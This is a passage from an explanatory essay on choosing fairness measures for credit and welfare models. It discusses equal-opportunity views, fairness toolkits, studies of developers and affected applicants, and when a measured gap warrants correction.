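Hertweck and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can mean either that groups have the same potential at birth or that they have the same abilities now. Schools, family income and connections can turn equal potential into unequal ability, which they call "life's bias". Someone might believe that groups a and b were born with equal potential, but that people in group b now earn less because employers discriminate against them. Group b's lower repayment rate is still real, so even for someone with this belief, Friedler and colleagues' rule gives no reason to equalise approvals.

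Even a complete account of why two groups differ does not settle which measure to use, because it also matters what the decision gives people. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to also reject the rule that demographic parity should be required if, and only if, the difference comes from injustice or faulty measurement. A further counterexample is a neighbourhood that a factory has illegally polluted. The residents' higher rate of lung disease is unjust, but a clinic should treat a larger share of them than of people from other neighbourhoods.

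### Three readings of equal opportunity

In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan approach the choice through three competing views of equal opportunity. The narrow view is that decision makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now. The broad view is that society should give people of equal ability and ambition the same prospects, which depends more on schools and other basic institutions than on any single decision. The middle view is that decision makers should discount differences that result from past injustice or misfortune. Texas does something like this by guaranteeing places at state-funded universities to students in the top 10 percent of their high school class.

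The table applies these views to the loan model. The measures in the last column are only an approximate match.

| View | What it asks for | Who bears the cost | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The bank lends to anyone likely enough to repay | Nobody | Calibration, with one threshold |
| Middle | The bank discounts part of the difference between the groups | The bank, which may pass the cost on | Separate thresholds that bring approval rates closer |
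| Broad | The government equalises people's chances long before they apply | Taxpayers | No measure of a single model |

The narrow view seems the easiest to apply, but it doesn't define what makes people similar. As in the dispute over bail, similarity could depend on people's estimated risk or on what they would actually do. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that an employer could define similar applicants as those who would accept equally low pay, and then treat them consistently. Applicants might think need should count too.

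The middle view has no natural stopping point. At its extreme, it could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, because they could have repaid it in a just world. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan borrow the economist John Roemer's question of when the competition starts. It seems harsh to hold 18-year-olds responsible for the quality of their schools, and more reasonable to judge senior job applicants by what they have done in their careers. People still disagree about where between those points responsibility begins.

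All three views concern people's chances of getting something, so they can miss an insult that leaves those chances unchanged. A bank could approve women and men at equal rates, with equal error rates, but require each woman to bring her husband's signature. None of the measures in the table would detect this. *Relative notions of fairness* includes disrespect among six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. On that account, the signature rule is wrong because it marks women as inferior.

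### What toolkits make easy

Developers often encounter these definitions through software. Fairlearn, a free package, takes a model's decisions and each person's group and reports how the groups compare. For the loan model, it would give a demographic parity difference of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.625. Fairlearn can also compare error rates if the developer has the true outcomes.

Fairlearn's guide defines unfairness by the harm a system does, and its list of harms includes stereotyping and erasure. But it says the package is most applicable to allocation harms and quality-of-service harms (where a product works worse for some people), because these are "easiest to measure". A developer can compute a selection ratio in seconds, but has to talk to refused applicants to find out whether they received an explanation they could challenge.

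Missing data give practitioners another reason to choose demographic parity, because a lender can compute it without knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Conventions built into software can also become rules. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the web demo of IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 treats demographic parity as satisfied when the ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths. They also cite Raghavan and colleagues, who found that vendors of hiring software treat this threshold as a hard constraint, although the law uses it only as a rule of thumb.

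According to Fairlearn's guide, some situations may have no suitable fairness measure, and developers should identify who might be harmed before they assess anything. However, *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) observes that the main toolkits concentrate on building the model, not on working out beforehand what fairness requires of it. By the time a developer starts using a toolkit, the team may already have settled the system's purpose and what it predicts.

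### What developers do

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in the recruitment messages, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. In interviews averaging about 45 minutes, they asked what fairness meant, how teams turned it into requirements and tested it, and what happened when it competed with other goals.

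Many participants began by confusing fairness with accuracy. One said that a model for a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80 percent. Such a model could be wrong about everyone in a group that made up a tenth of the data. After some discussion, 12 participants described fairness mainly in terms of good data, such as a balanced dataset, and 10 in terms of how the model behaves.

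Only three participants used explicit fairness measures. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as overall accuracy, and 12 made ad hoc checks or none. One of the better ad hoc checks tested whether a chatbot gave equal results for the same query with Christian and Muslim test cases. Ten participants said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, so nobody could later find out which definition a team had used or why.

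Four participants named unclear definitions or measures as an obstacle, but competing priorities were a much more common problem. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen participants left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value.

The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, and some participants worked on satellite images or wireless networks, where unfairness between groups of people may seldom arise. Still, the interviews suggest that a better decision tree for choosing a definition may not be what developers need most. The participant with the most sophisticated methods was a data science manager who used Fairlearn and compared several measures. Even he said that his team would give fairness low priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as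 a product requirement". A legal duty to test for bias, like those some employers face, could make fairness a product requirement.

### What affected people choose

In *I think this is fair*, a study first released in September 2025, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 potential credit applicants without AI training to choose how to measure fairness. Each spent nearly two hours with a prototype that showed a simple model's credit ratings for 200 people in an old German dataset. Participants selected the traits that mattered for fairness, chose a measure for each, and set how much unfairness they would accept. They could use any of eight existing measures or describe their own.

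Four participants cared only about whether the model used the right information to judge ability to repay. The researchers analysed the other 26, who judged fairness by the model's results and chose fairness measures 128 times in total.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A custom measure | 28 |
| Equal false negative rates | 20 |
| Equal approval rates among people alike in some legitimate respect | 18 |
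| Similar results for similar people | 18 |
| Error-rate parity | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

No participant chose demographic parity, one of the measures developers use most, but this does not mean the public rejects it. Participants could see each person's true credit rating, which makes a measure that does not use this information look crude. The prototype also described the strengths and limits of every measure, which may have influenced their choices. People who distrusted the records, as many do with arrest records, might choose differently.

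The participants also selected traits that discrimination law does not protect. Twenty-one selected gender and 20 selected age, but 15 selected whether the applicant had a telephone, which several thought should not affect a credit rating. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different traits. For the most common combinations of trait and measure, they would accept an average gap of about 3 to 6 percent, while developers often allow 10 or 20 percent.

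In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words, then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that software could test. The participants wrote 47 criteria, 18 of which concerned the model's inputs instead of its results. Twelve participants wrote at least one criterion of this kind. One participant would accept the model only if developers had trained it without gender, foreign-worker status or telephone. Another would allow gender and age in the data but give them no weight, and wanted credit history to count most.

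Someone may object to being judged by sex or nationality whatever the result, and that objection is at least partly about respect. Comparing approval or error rates cannot capture it. One participant who wanted protection against nationality bias explained, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason".

Removing an input such as sex often does not achieve what people want. A model can infer sex from other information, and leaving it out can itself cause harm, as when COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending.

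The criteria that people write can also conflict. One participant combined counterfactual fairness with demographic parity, so that changing a person's recorded gender would never change the rating, and men and women would get good ratings equally often. A model that ignores gender always meets the first condition. If the women in the data have smaller savings and the model uses savings, it will probably fail the second. The bank could equalise the ratings by setting separate thresholds for women and men, but a change of gender could then change someone's rating. It could also stop using savings, but the model would then be less accurate. The participant's idea of fairness is reasonable, but someone still has to choose between these options.

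### When a gap is firm enough to act on

Whatever measure a team adopts, it will almost always find some gap, because two groups rarely have identical rates. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a way to decide what to do about it. For each gap, they consider

- g, its observed size
- p, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter
- w, a measure of uncertainty, such as the width of the confidence interval
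- n, the number of relevant cases in the group concerned.

Depending on these numbers and on the costs of being wrong, the team corrects the model, collects more data, keeps monitoring or does nothing.

In the loan example, the gap in false negative rates is 15 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 points, which is good evidence of a substantial gap. Suppose the bank had instead audited only 100 applicants in each group and found that it had wrongly refused 8 of the 80 people in group a who would have repaid and 15 of the 60 in group b. The rates would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. If the bank thinks any gap above 5 points matters, there is roughly a 94 percent chance that the true gap exceeds that. But its size is very uncertain, so the bank could follow Fan and Wang's approach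 and collect more data before changing the model.

Fan and Wang applied their method to 38 audits of standard datasets. Under a rule based only on the size of the gap, the model needed correction in 32 of them. Under their method, only 8 of those 32 needed immediate correction, while 20 needed more data and 4 needed monitoring. In simulations, where the true gap was known, the method reduced the false alarm rate from 37 to 4 percent and the rate of missed bias from 16 to 5 percent.

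The method works less well when serious bias is rare, because evidence builds up slowly and the team waits too long. In such cases, the tuned version's decisions had a cost 55 percent higher than those of the best available rule. This is a serious weakness, since the people a system's designers overlooked often belong to small groups. An airport that waited for firm statistics could go on stopping travellers whose bodies its scanner does not recognise, because too few of them fly to provide the evidence quickly. Fan and Wang accept that rare but severe harms may call for precautionary policies.

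The team also has to decide how large a gap matters and how much worse it is to miss a real gap than to act on a false one. If the team collects more data first, as the manager of Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot wanted to do, some people bear the suspected harm in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the harm can be reversed, which a confidence interval does not measure.

### Who should decide

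Developers often choose the definition of fairness, if anyone does. When Boufaied and colleagues asked study participants who interpreted fairness requirements, nine mentioned technical or subject experts and only four mentioned management. Developers know which measures the data can support and how much each would reduce accuracy. But they have no special authority to say whether refusing a good borrower is worse than lending to someone who will default.

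Lawyers can tell a bank what the law prohibits, but a lawful model can still treat people badly. A company that leaves the choice of definition to its lawyers is also likely to adopt whichever measure a regulator already recognises, even where another would be more informative.

The people affected by the decisions suffer from the errors, and on Anderson's view they are owed a justification they could accept. But they disagree with one another, as the credit studies show. Luo and colleagues consider several ways to combine their views. Developers could adopt the most popular choices, but a prejudiced majority might then leave a minority unprotected. Participants could negotiate, but this is slow and may end in deadlock. Software could search for a model that satisfies as many demands as possible, but these methods are at an early stage, and someone would have to decide how much each demand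 counts.

When the state imposes decisions, as in bail and welfare, elected bodies seem best placed to decide what a system is for and which errors are tolerable, because voters can remove their members. But these bodies may neglect an unpopular minority, so affected groups need more than a consultation, perhaps a right to delay a system until officials have answered their objections. A private lender has more freedom, but legislators can still require it to publish which fairness measure it chose and why.

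There is little evidence that participation changes what happens to people. The credit studies suggest that people without AI training choose differently from developers, although the researchers compared their choices with published accounts of expert practice rather than giving experts the same task. The studies did not change any lender's model or loan decisions. There is some evidence from a real system in Amsterdam, where welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to remove age from Smart Check but not to cancel the pilot. Officials may accept advice about a model's inputs more readily than advice not to use the model.
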